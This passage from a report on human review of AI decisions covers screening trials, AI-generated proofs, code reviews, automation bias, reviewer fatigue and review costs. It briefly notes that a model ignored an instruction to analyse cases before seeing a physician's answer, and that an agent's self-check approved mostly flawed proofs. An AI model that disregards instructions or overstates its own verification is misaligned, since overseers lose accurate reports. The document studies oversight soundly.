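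exp(−2N(α − R)²) ≤ δ/5

where N is the number of calibration questions and R is the rate of mismatches on them, which must be below α. Among the settings that pass, they choose the cheapest.

They set α at 0.30, δ at 0.05 and N at 100. By this formula, a setting passes only if the cascade makes at most 14 mismatches on the 100 questions, so about half of the permitted error is a safety margin. Without a margin, picking the cheapest setting that met the target on the calibration questions broke the requirement, and the mismatch rate reached about 0.4 with only ten calibration questions. Each language model alone also failed the requirement. The guaranteed cascade cost less than sending every question to the expert.

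The guarantee covers less than it seems to:

- It concerns the rate over all questions, and a referred question counts as correct by definition. If half of the questions go to the expert, up to 60% of the automated answers could be wrong without breaking the 30% limit.
- Stricter limits need much more data. For a limit of 1%, the formula requires about 23,000 calibration questions without a single mismatch, though an exact binomial test would need only about 460.
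- It assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Hou and colleagues show how to allow for a known amount of distribution shift by lowering the limit. With a shift of 0.10 on their scale, the cascade could make at most four mismatches in 100.

They also set the cost of an expert's answer at 10 and the larger model's at 7. A real expert would cost far more relative to a model of that size, so the reported savings do not apply to other settings.

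### When confidence is wrong

A model is calibrated if about 90% of the predictions to which it gives a 90% chance turn out to be right. Chow's rule depends on these probabilities being right. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

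Suppose a model reports a 95% chance of being right on each of 1,000 cases but is right on only 80% of them. If passing a case to a person counts as a tenth of an error, the model settles every case itself, because its scores imply only 50 errors and passing them all on would count as 100. It actually makes 200 errors. An underconfident model instead passes on cases it would have got right. In Hou and colleagues' system, the guarantee still holds when the scores are poor, but more questions reach the expert.

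If the model is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, a designer can adjust the scores or move the threshold. Scores that put the cases in the wrong order are harder to fix. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a condition for when raising the threshold helps. Accuracy on the cases the model settles never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no confidence band is more accurate than all the cases above it combined. Raising the threshold past a band removes that band from the average, and the average falls only if the band was more accurate than the cases that remain. A team can check the condition on held-out data by sorting cases into confidence bands and comparing their accuracy.

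Doku tested the idea on 10,000 hospital stays that a model had to assign to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily with confidence, but few cases reached a useful level. The counts below are based on the rounded shares in the paper.

| Confidence threshold | Stays settled by the model | Left for people | Accuracy on settled stays | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 34.8% | about 6,500 |
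| 0.4 | 2,300 | 7,700 | 64.3% | about 820 |
| 0.6 | 800 | 9,200 | 86.4% | about 110 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 9,700 | 93.0% | about 20 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 9,910 | 98.6% | about 1 |

The condition can thus hold perfectly while the cascade saves people almost no work. It also does not cover how well people handle the cases they receive.

The condition can fail when data change over time. In a test on film ratings, Doku measured confidence by the number of past ratings for a user and a film. For new users, leaving out the least certain 25% of predictions reduced the average error from 1.057 to 1.012. When the model was trained on early ratings and tested on later ones, leaving out 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but leaving out 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than leaving out none. A long rating history helps little once tastes have changed. Measuring confidence by disagreement among five versions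 of the model worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A hospital that is more confident in predictions for patients with long records could have the same problem after a change in treatment.

### When reviewers' time is fixed

Chow's rule lets the number of passed cases vary, but a ward has a fixed number of nurses. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three ways to set up the problem. A designer can set a penalty for each passed case, a limit on the error rate of the settled cases, or a minimum share of cases that the model must settle. They prove that the best rule has the same form in all three setups. It passes on the cases whose expected error is above some threshold and, if necessary, chooses at random among those exactly at the threshold.

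When review capacity is fixed, the threshold falls where the reviewers run out of time, so the scores only have to rank the cases correctly. The threshold also implies a trade-off between reviews and errors. If the last case that fits has an expected error of 0.3, the hospital is acting as though one review were worth 0.3 errors. A designer who fixes the reviewers' workload cannot also fix the error rate, which then depends on the model.

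Suppose the reviewer in the worked example has time to read only 540 of the 1,080 flags, and no one acts on the rest. Reading a random half would catch about 41 of the 90 true flags. If 75 of the true flags are in the half the model scores highest, reading that half instead would catch about 68.

Ranking cases by the model's uncertainty is no longer enough when the person's accuracy also varies from case to case. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of being right on one case and the person 60%, while on another the model has 80% and the person 98%. The model is less certain about the first case, but if the person has time for only one, they should take the second, because their review adds 18 points there and only 5 on the first. Ranking cases by this gain requires good estimates of both the model's and the person's accuracy on each case.

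After a distribution shift, a cascade can also flag more cases than its reviewers can read. If the base rate in the worked example doubles to 2%, the number of flags rises only from 1,080 to 1,160, because most flags are false. If the base rate stays at 1% but the model's false-positive rate rises from 10% to 15%, as it might after a change in how staff record a measurement, the number rises to 1,575, and the additional flags are false alarms.

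## What human review has added in working cascades

Breast screening was already a cascade before models were added. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting may then decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the paper on the German PRAIM study, says that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most without signs of cancer, and that there are too few people to do this work. Large prospective studies have tested models in breast screening, so the evidence on what each stage contributes is better than for most cascades.

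### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial used a model's score from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The model also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

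*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the woman's last scheduled round. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper. The recall rates cover only the first 80,033 women and come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

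| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled, interim analysis | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common. They required the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates between the two groups to stay below 1.20. It ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which met the requirement but is still compatible with an 18% increase. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance.

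Interval cancers count as missed here, so sensitivity in the AI-supported group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, and little from the 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next round, and a few might never have caused harm. The position paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but none of these figures measures deaths.

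AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If every mammogram in the control group was read twice, those in the AI-supported group were read 1.12 times on average, so about one in eight still had a second reader. The trial suggests that a second radiologist adds little on low-scoring mammograms when the first has a model's help. It cannot measure what the first radiologist added, because the model did not decide alone in any group.

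PRAIM used a model to sort mammograms and to act as a safety net. Radiologists at 12 German sites chose whether to open each examination in a viewer with AI support. The model marked more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the model rated highly suspicious, the viewer raised an alert and showed the suspicious region. The radiologist could then keep the first verdict or change it, and a change sent the case to the consensus meeting.

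The study covered 463,094 women, and for 260,739 of them at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the other. Recalls were nearly equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Because the radiologists decided when to use the viewer, the groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

### Cancers that only the model flagged

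ScreenTrustCAD, a study at one Stockholm hospital, tests more directly what each reader adds, because two radiologists and a model read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists made their first judgement without seeing the model's result. A mammogram above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. Dembrower and colleagues could therefore count how many cancers each combination of readers had sent to the meeting among the same 55,581 women.

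| Who could send a case to the meeting | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the model | 261 |
| The model alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the model | 269 |

The model flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the radiologists flagged 23 that the model missed. These counts include only cancers that the meeting agreed to investigate.

In a follow-up analysis, Dembrower and colleagues reported that the meeting recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the model, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. But among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the model had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist.

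These rates and the 19 cancers imply about 86 recalls and roughly 1,800 dismissals among the model-only cases. Human review therefore spared many women an unnecessary recall. But the meeting also seems to have applied a stricter standard to the model's flags than to a radiologist's. It could probably have recalled more of the model-only cases and still found cancer in a larger share of those recalls than among the cases that a single radiologist had flagged. The figures don't prove this, because the meeting presumably picked the most convincing cases, and the cases it dismissed may have contained very few cancers.

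The safety net in PRAIM produced a similar pattern before cases reached the meeting. It raised 3,959 alerts, and radiologists changed their verdict after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of these recalls found cancer, about twice the share for all recalls in the AI group (17.9%). Radiologists overrode the other 2,882 alerts. The published results did not include interval cancers, so nobody could yet say how often these overrides were wrong.

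Radiologists in MASAI probably cleared a number of women whom the model had rightly scored as high-risk, though the evidence is indirect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian screening records, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45.0% of the cancers that later appeared between rounds. If MASAI's radiologists had found the tumour in every such case, these interval cancers might have fallen by nearly half. They fell by 12%, and the 95% interval allows for a fall of at most 35%.

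They may still have read the images carefully, because a high score can reflect something other than the tumour that later appears. About one mammogram in eight had a second reader, while fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer, so the highest score was usually a false alarm. To learn how often its meeting is wrong, a hospital has to record each dismissed flag and check years later whether the woman developed cancer at the flagged spot.

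### Sorting a model's mathematical proofs

Radiologists check a verdict on an image they can read themselves. People who sort a generative system's output have to judge a whole argument it has written, and may need hours to find the flaw in it.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran such a cascade at Google DeepMind. They gave Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini model, 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open. A second part of the agent checked each answer in ordinary language and kept 212. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly narrowed these to 27, which a smaller group of experts examined closely.

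The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the candidates:

| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the problem that Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Without human review, a reader who trusted Aletheia's own check would have been misled about 14 times out of 15. Only four of the 13 answers seemed to be new. For five others, Aletheia had found a published solution, and for the remaining four it had worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. The experts thought that none of the four new results would make a research paper on its own.

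The team spent the most time finding out whether someone had already solved the problem and whether its wording matched what Erdős had intended, which was harder than checking whether a proof was correct. The number of apparently new solutions was once nine, but it kept falling as outside experts, and then the public, pointed to earlier work. Mathematicians also disagreed about whether one proof was correct. Four of the five who graded it accepted it, but the fifth found a key step too loose, and they could not settle the disagreement by discussion.

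The study measures the precision of the agent's check but not its sensitivity, because nobody graded the 488 answers the agent rejected. The quick first pass by non-specialists may also have discarded some good answers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it favoured speed, which may have made the judgements noisier.

### When software checks the proofs

OpenAI relied much less on people when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a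 computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Readers soon found errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof and in one to correct a citation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority that had no Lean proof.

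A handful of withdrawals in the first days is weak evidence of the true error rate, because the number of withdrawals depends on how many manuscripts someone has read closely. Some manuscripts are hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

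Lean can relieve people of checking the steps, but it leaves them several other tasks:

- Someone has to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the problem. Lean would accept a valid proof of a misread statement, so it would not have exposed the 50 misreadings in the Erdős study.
- Someone has to compare the code with the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge did this for OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thought the code did contain a solution, but a different one.
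- Someone has to search for earlier work. In another recent result from an OpenAI model, Scientific American reports, the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, and the result was less novel than it had first appeared.

People can also do part of this work before the model starts. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 problems that Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so no expert had to grade a written argument. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. A score on this test means more than a score on an unsorted list, because an expert has already judged the problems worth solving.

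### Reviewing twice as many changes to software

Programmers submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI tools within a year.

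Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this increase reflects company-wide trends. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI use itself contributed a factor of 1.46.

The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its baseline. The study reports the share of pull requests that got each kind of review, and the table applies those shares to an imaginary company that starts with 100 pull requests.

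| Pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With at least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague looked at grew ninefold. Silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. Changes with an AI label took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, after adjustment for author, date and size. He and colleagues quote developers who describe reviewing AI output as "an endless stream of AI slop".

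Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change declined slightly. The lost human reviews may have rarely caught a serious defect, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same ones. The damage may also take longer to show, or take a form that these two measures miss, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The data cannot separate these explanations because the company changed both kinds of review at once.

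Studies of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, give a mixed picture of how closely people review AI-written changes:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The typical rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.
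- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review. Such changes from people with little stake in a project won approval faster than those from its core members.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for code written by people.

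The projects may be both skipping some AI-written changes and working harder on others. An average review rate would hide this.

### Bug reports that maintainers have to disprove

The people who maintain an open-source project have less control over their workload than a company does, because anyone can send them a report. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In July 2025, he estimated that about 20% of the security reports submitted that year were AI-generated nonsense and that only about 5% of all submissions had described a genuine vulnerability. By his account, each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours.

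At those rates, the team read 20 reports to find one real problem and spent at least 30 hours of work on them (20 × 3 × 0.5). In January 2026, Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying for security reports. He wrote that more than 15% of reports had been genuine in earlier years, and he hoped that ending the payments would discourage careless submissions.

In autumn 2025, however, a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible defects he had found with AI tools, and Stenberg credited it with leading to about 50 corrections. The tools may have been better than those behind the earlier reports, but Rogers was also skilled and put his name to the list. A project benefits most if such a person checks the findings before they reach the maintainers, because maintainers lose hours to unchecked reports while the sender saves only a few minutes.

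### Compared with the better of the two alone

A cascade can do better than either people or the model alone and still do worse than the other. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compares human-AI combinations with whichever of the two did better alone. It expresses the experiments' 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

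| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the model | +0.46 |
| The same, where the model was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The 95% interval for the overall loss runs from −0.39 to −0.07. The losses were in decision tasks, such as diagnosis, while results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the model at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

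Most of the experiments tested advice, and very few divided the work in advance as a cascade does, so the averages may not apply to a well-designed division of cases.

In two trials of diagnostic advice from language models, clinicians working with the model did not outscore the model alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this with a system built for collaboration. Their 70 clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's diagnosis before making their own and 82% when they saw it afterward, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who worked with it was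 not statistically significant.

Breast screening is an exception to this pattern. In ScreenTrustCAD, the two radiologists found 250 cancers, the model found 246, and all three together found 269, 8% more than the radiologists alone. The radiologists and the model were about equally good but missed different cancers, and the radiologists made their first judgement without seeing the model's. The Erdős study is closer to the cases in which people outperform the model. The experts could recognise a worthless proof far more reliably than the agent, which could attempt 700 problems in a week.

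## Why human filters fail and what they cost

Nobody yet knew how often radiologists in the German screening study were wrong to override the model's alerts. Experiments can measure such mistakes because the researchers plant the errors and know the right answers. Reviewers fail for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence points to a different answer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. A reviewer makes a commission error by following a wrong output, and an omission error by failing to act because no alarm sounded.

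*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

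Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without advice, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice.

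*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared how the same readers performed when given right and wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
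|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. The suggestions did not come from a real model, and their 30% error rate is probably higher than a hospital would accept. Readers who see fewer errors have fewer chances to learn that they should check, so the bias could be stronger in practice.

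Reviewers can also read a case correctly and still act on the machine's mistake. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees who saw wrong risk estimates changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. A hospital that audited only the categories would miss such errors.

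Some evidence from ordinary clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the comparison would not detect a doctor who followed an occasional wrong suggestion.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

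Reviewers who write down their own answer first can compare the model's answer with it. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this on trainee teachers. Participants read 12 classroom scenarios and chose one of four plans and one of four reasons for it. Half of the recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, for example, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

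| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Repeated the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and reason, sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first gained 16.2 points when the advice was wrong and lost 1.0 point when it was right. On these averages, it helps overall if more than about 6% of a model's recommendations are wrong, counting all mistakes as equally serious. But the interval for the loss is wide, and if the true loss were 5 points, that threshold would be about 24%.

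In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians who judged first did not differ significantly in overall score from those who saw the model's answer first, and the second group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The two experiments are compatible because the advice given to physicians contained no planted errors and the model alone far outscored unaided physicians, so following it would usually help.

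Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's answers depended on the physician's. They had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. To get two independent opinions, a designer also has to withhold the person's answer from the model.

Another remedy is to show reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the traffic light marked doubtful answers, the gain may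 come from extra information rather than closer attention. The gain would also be smaller wherever the rating models make the same mistakes as the model they rate.

### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues brought this to wide attention in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. Eye-movement studies show part of the reason. People who expect few targets look at fewer objects in each image and more readily report that no target is present, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

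Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine work than in that session. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for miss rates of up to 30%.

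A cascade changes how rare the targets are for each reviewer. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer who confirms flags sees a positive about once every 12 cases, while a reviewer who checks the unflagged cases sees one about every 900. The second reviewer is therefore far more exposed to this problem, even if both are equally skilled.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several plausible remedies that have failed: forced delays, displays split in half, and eye trackers that point out unsearched areas. Having two people search gave mixed results, while planted test cases did better.

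In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls. Each student did 250 real searches both with and without planted targets, and 10% of the real searches contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 planted Ts among the real searches and revealed each one after the student answered. The other students got a single block of 50 test searches, half of which contained a T.

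With both versions, students found a larger share of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that no T was present (2.99 seconds compared with 2.76). Further experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone was not responsible. The planted targets helped most with real targets that resembled them.

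Airports already use a similar system, which projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. The evidence for using one in hospitals is less clear. An earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

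Planting positives also takes time. The scattered targets in Becker and colleagues' experiment raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. In a queue of 1,000 cases with ten positives, a hospital would have to add 100 planted positives to reach 10%, and 320, or almost a third more work, to reach 25%. If the result about resemblance carries over to feature screens, an expert who practises on planted leaks will get better at spotting leaks but not links that differ between hospitals.

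### Approving by routine

Large queues leave little time for each case. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of 631 seconds on a difficult case when they saw the model's answer first and 688 seconds when they made their own judgment first. At that pace, a reviewer gets through 31 to 34 cases in six hours. A reviewer with 200 cases in the same six hours must either spend only 108 seconds on each or leave most of them unread.

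As the number of code changes grew at the software company studied by He et al., far more of them went without any human review. The study does not show whether the remaining reviews became less careful, because a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it for ten minutes or not at all.

Experiments on sustained attention provide only indirect evidence. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that their participants watched for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A tired nurse can likewise look at a record again, but may choose not to.

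Rotating reviewers and shortening queues are natural remedies, but neither the physician trials nor Becker and colleagues tested them. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted cases to find out when a person's performance drops and a break is due. For example, if a hospital's reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors in the first hour of a shift and 60 of 100 in the fourth, the hospital has a reason to rotate them after three hours. It can then repeat the measurement to see whether rotation helped.

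How often reviewers overrule the model is a poor substitute for planted errors in testing whether they review carefully, because a careful reviewer should agree with an accurate model nearly all the time. Green notes that European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, but a quota for disagreement would encourage wrong overrides.

### Losing the skill

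A reviewer can judge a model's output only while they can still do the task without it. Four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced a polyp-detecting system in late 2021 and then randomly assigned procedures to use it or not. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports on 1,443 procedures done without AI by 19 physicians, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures. The physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the system was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

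HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the 6.0-point fall. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the comparison is between periods before and after AI exposure, so the patients or the workload may have changed in other ways.

The data cover only September 2021 to March 2022, a short time in which to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. Physicians who had grown used to an assistant may instead have searched less thoroughly when it was switched off. Detection fell in the unaided procedures these physicians were still doing, so regular unaided work may not be enough to prevent the decline.

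Yan also tested trainee teachers about two weeks later, without AI advice, to look for a lasting effect. Those who had judged before seeing the advice got 47.2% right, compared with 40.8% for those who had seen the advice first. The interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 14.4 points, so it is unclear whether judging first protects a skill.

### Feature lists that go out of date

An expert screen can also fail when the experts judged correctly, because they usually judge a list once, while hospitals keep changing their forms, tests and software. Suppose an expert accepted "lactate ordered" when doctors ordered the test only for deteriorating patients. If the hospital later starts to measure lactate in every patient on admission, the feature will have a different meaning.

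If a screen accepts 250 features and each has a 3% chance per year of changing its meaning, about 22 will have changed after three years. Rejected features can also become acceptable. If the specialist who prescribed cimetidine for porphyria leaves, the drug stops being a leak, though continuing to exclude it would do little harm.

A record of expert approval may also discourage people from testing the model later. Green argues that human oversight gives agencies a false sense of security about individual decisions, and a feature list marked "approved by clinicians" could have the same effect on developers. They might skip a test at a second hospital because they assume the clinicians have already dealt with any problems it would reveal, even though the clinicians may only have looked for leaks.

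A team can reduce both risks by keeping records. For each feature, it should record the date, the question the expert answered, and the fact the answer depends on, such as who orders the test. When that fact changes, the team should review the feature again. It should also archive the rejected columns so that it can later train models with and without them and compare the models on new data.

### A cost model

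Reviewing costs the number of items times the time per item times the wage. The benefit is the harm that the reviewer prevents by removing wrong items, minus the harm of rejecting sound ones. For N items,

net benefit = N × [p·s·H − (1 − p)·f·h − t·w]

Here p is the share of items that are wrong, s is the share of wrong items the reviewer catches, and f is the share of sound items the reviewer rejects. H is the harm of leaving a wrong item in place, h is the harm of rejecting a sound one, t is the time per item, and w is the wage.

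All the inputs below are illustrative. The queue consists of decisions that a model has already made and that a person can overturn.

| | Screen of 300 features | Daily queue of 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wage per hour | $150 | $90 |
| Cost of the review | $3,000, once | $1,500 a day |
| Wrong items | 30 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
| Wrong items caught | 24 (80%) | 7 (70%) |
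| Sound items rejected | 27 (10%) | 3.8 (2%) |
| Harm per wrong item left in place | $2,000 | $400 |
| Harm per sound item rejected | $500 | $400 |
| Net benefit | +$31,500 | −$220 a day |

In the feature screen, rejecting sound features costs $13,500, more than four times as much as the expert's time. The screen would lose $9,000 if deleting a sound feature did as much harm as keeping a spurious one, or about $3,150 if only 3% of the candidates were spurious.

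Review pays when p is above

(f·h + t·w) / (s·H + f·h)

This comes to 3.6% for the features and 5.4% for the queue. The queue in the table has a 5% error rate, so full review loses money. At a 10% error rate, full review would gain $2,660 a day.

One remedy is for reviewers to judge each case before seeing the AI's answer. Physicians who did this in Everett and colleagues' trial took 57 seconds longer per case, though the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, then on the same figures the remedy would add $285 a day to the cost of the queue and would pay for itself if it prevented one more $400 error a day.

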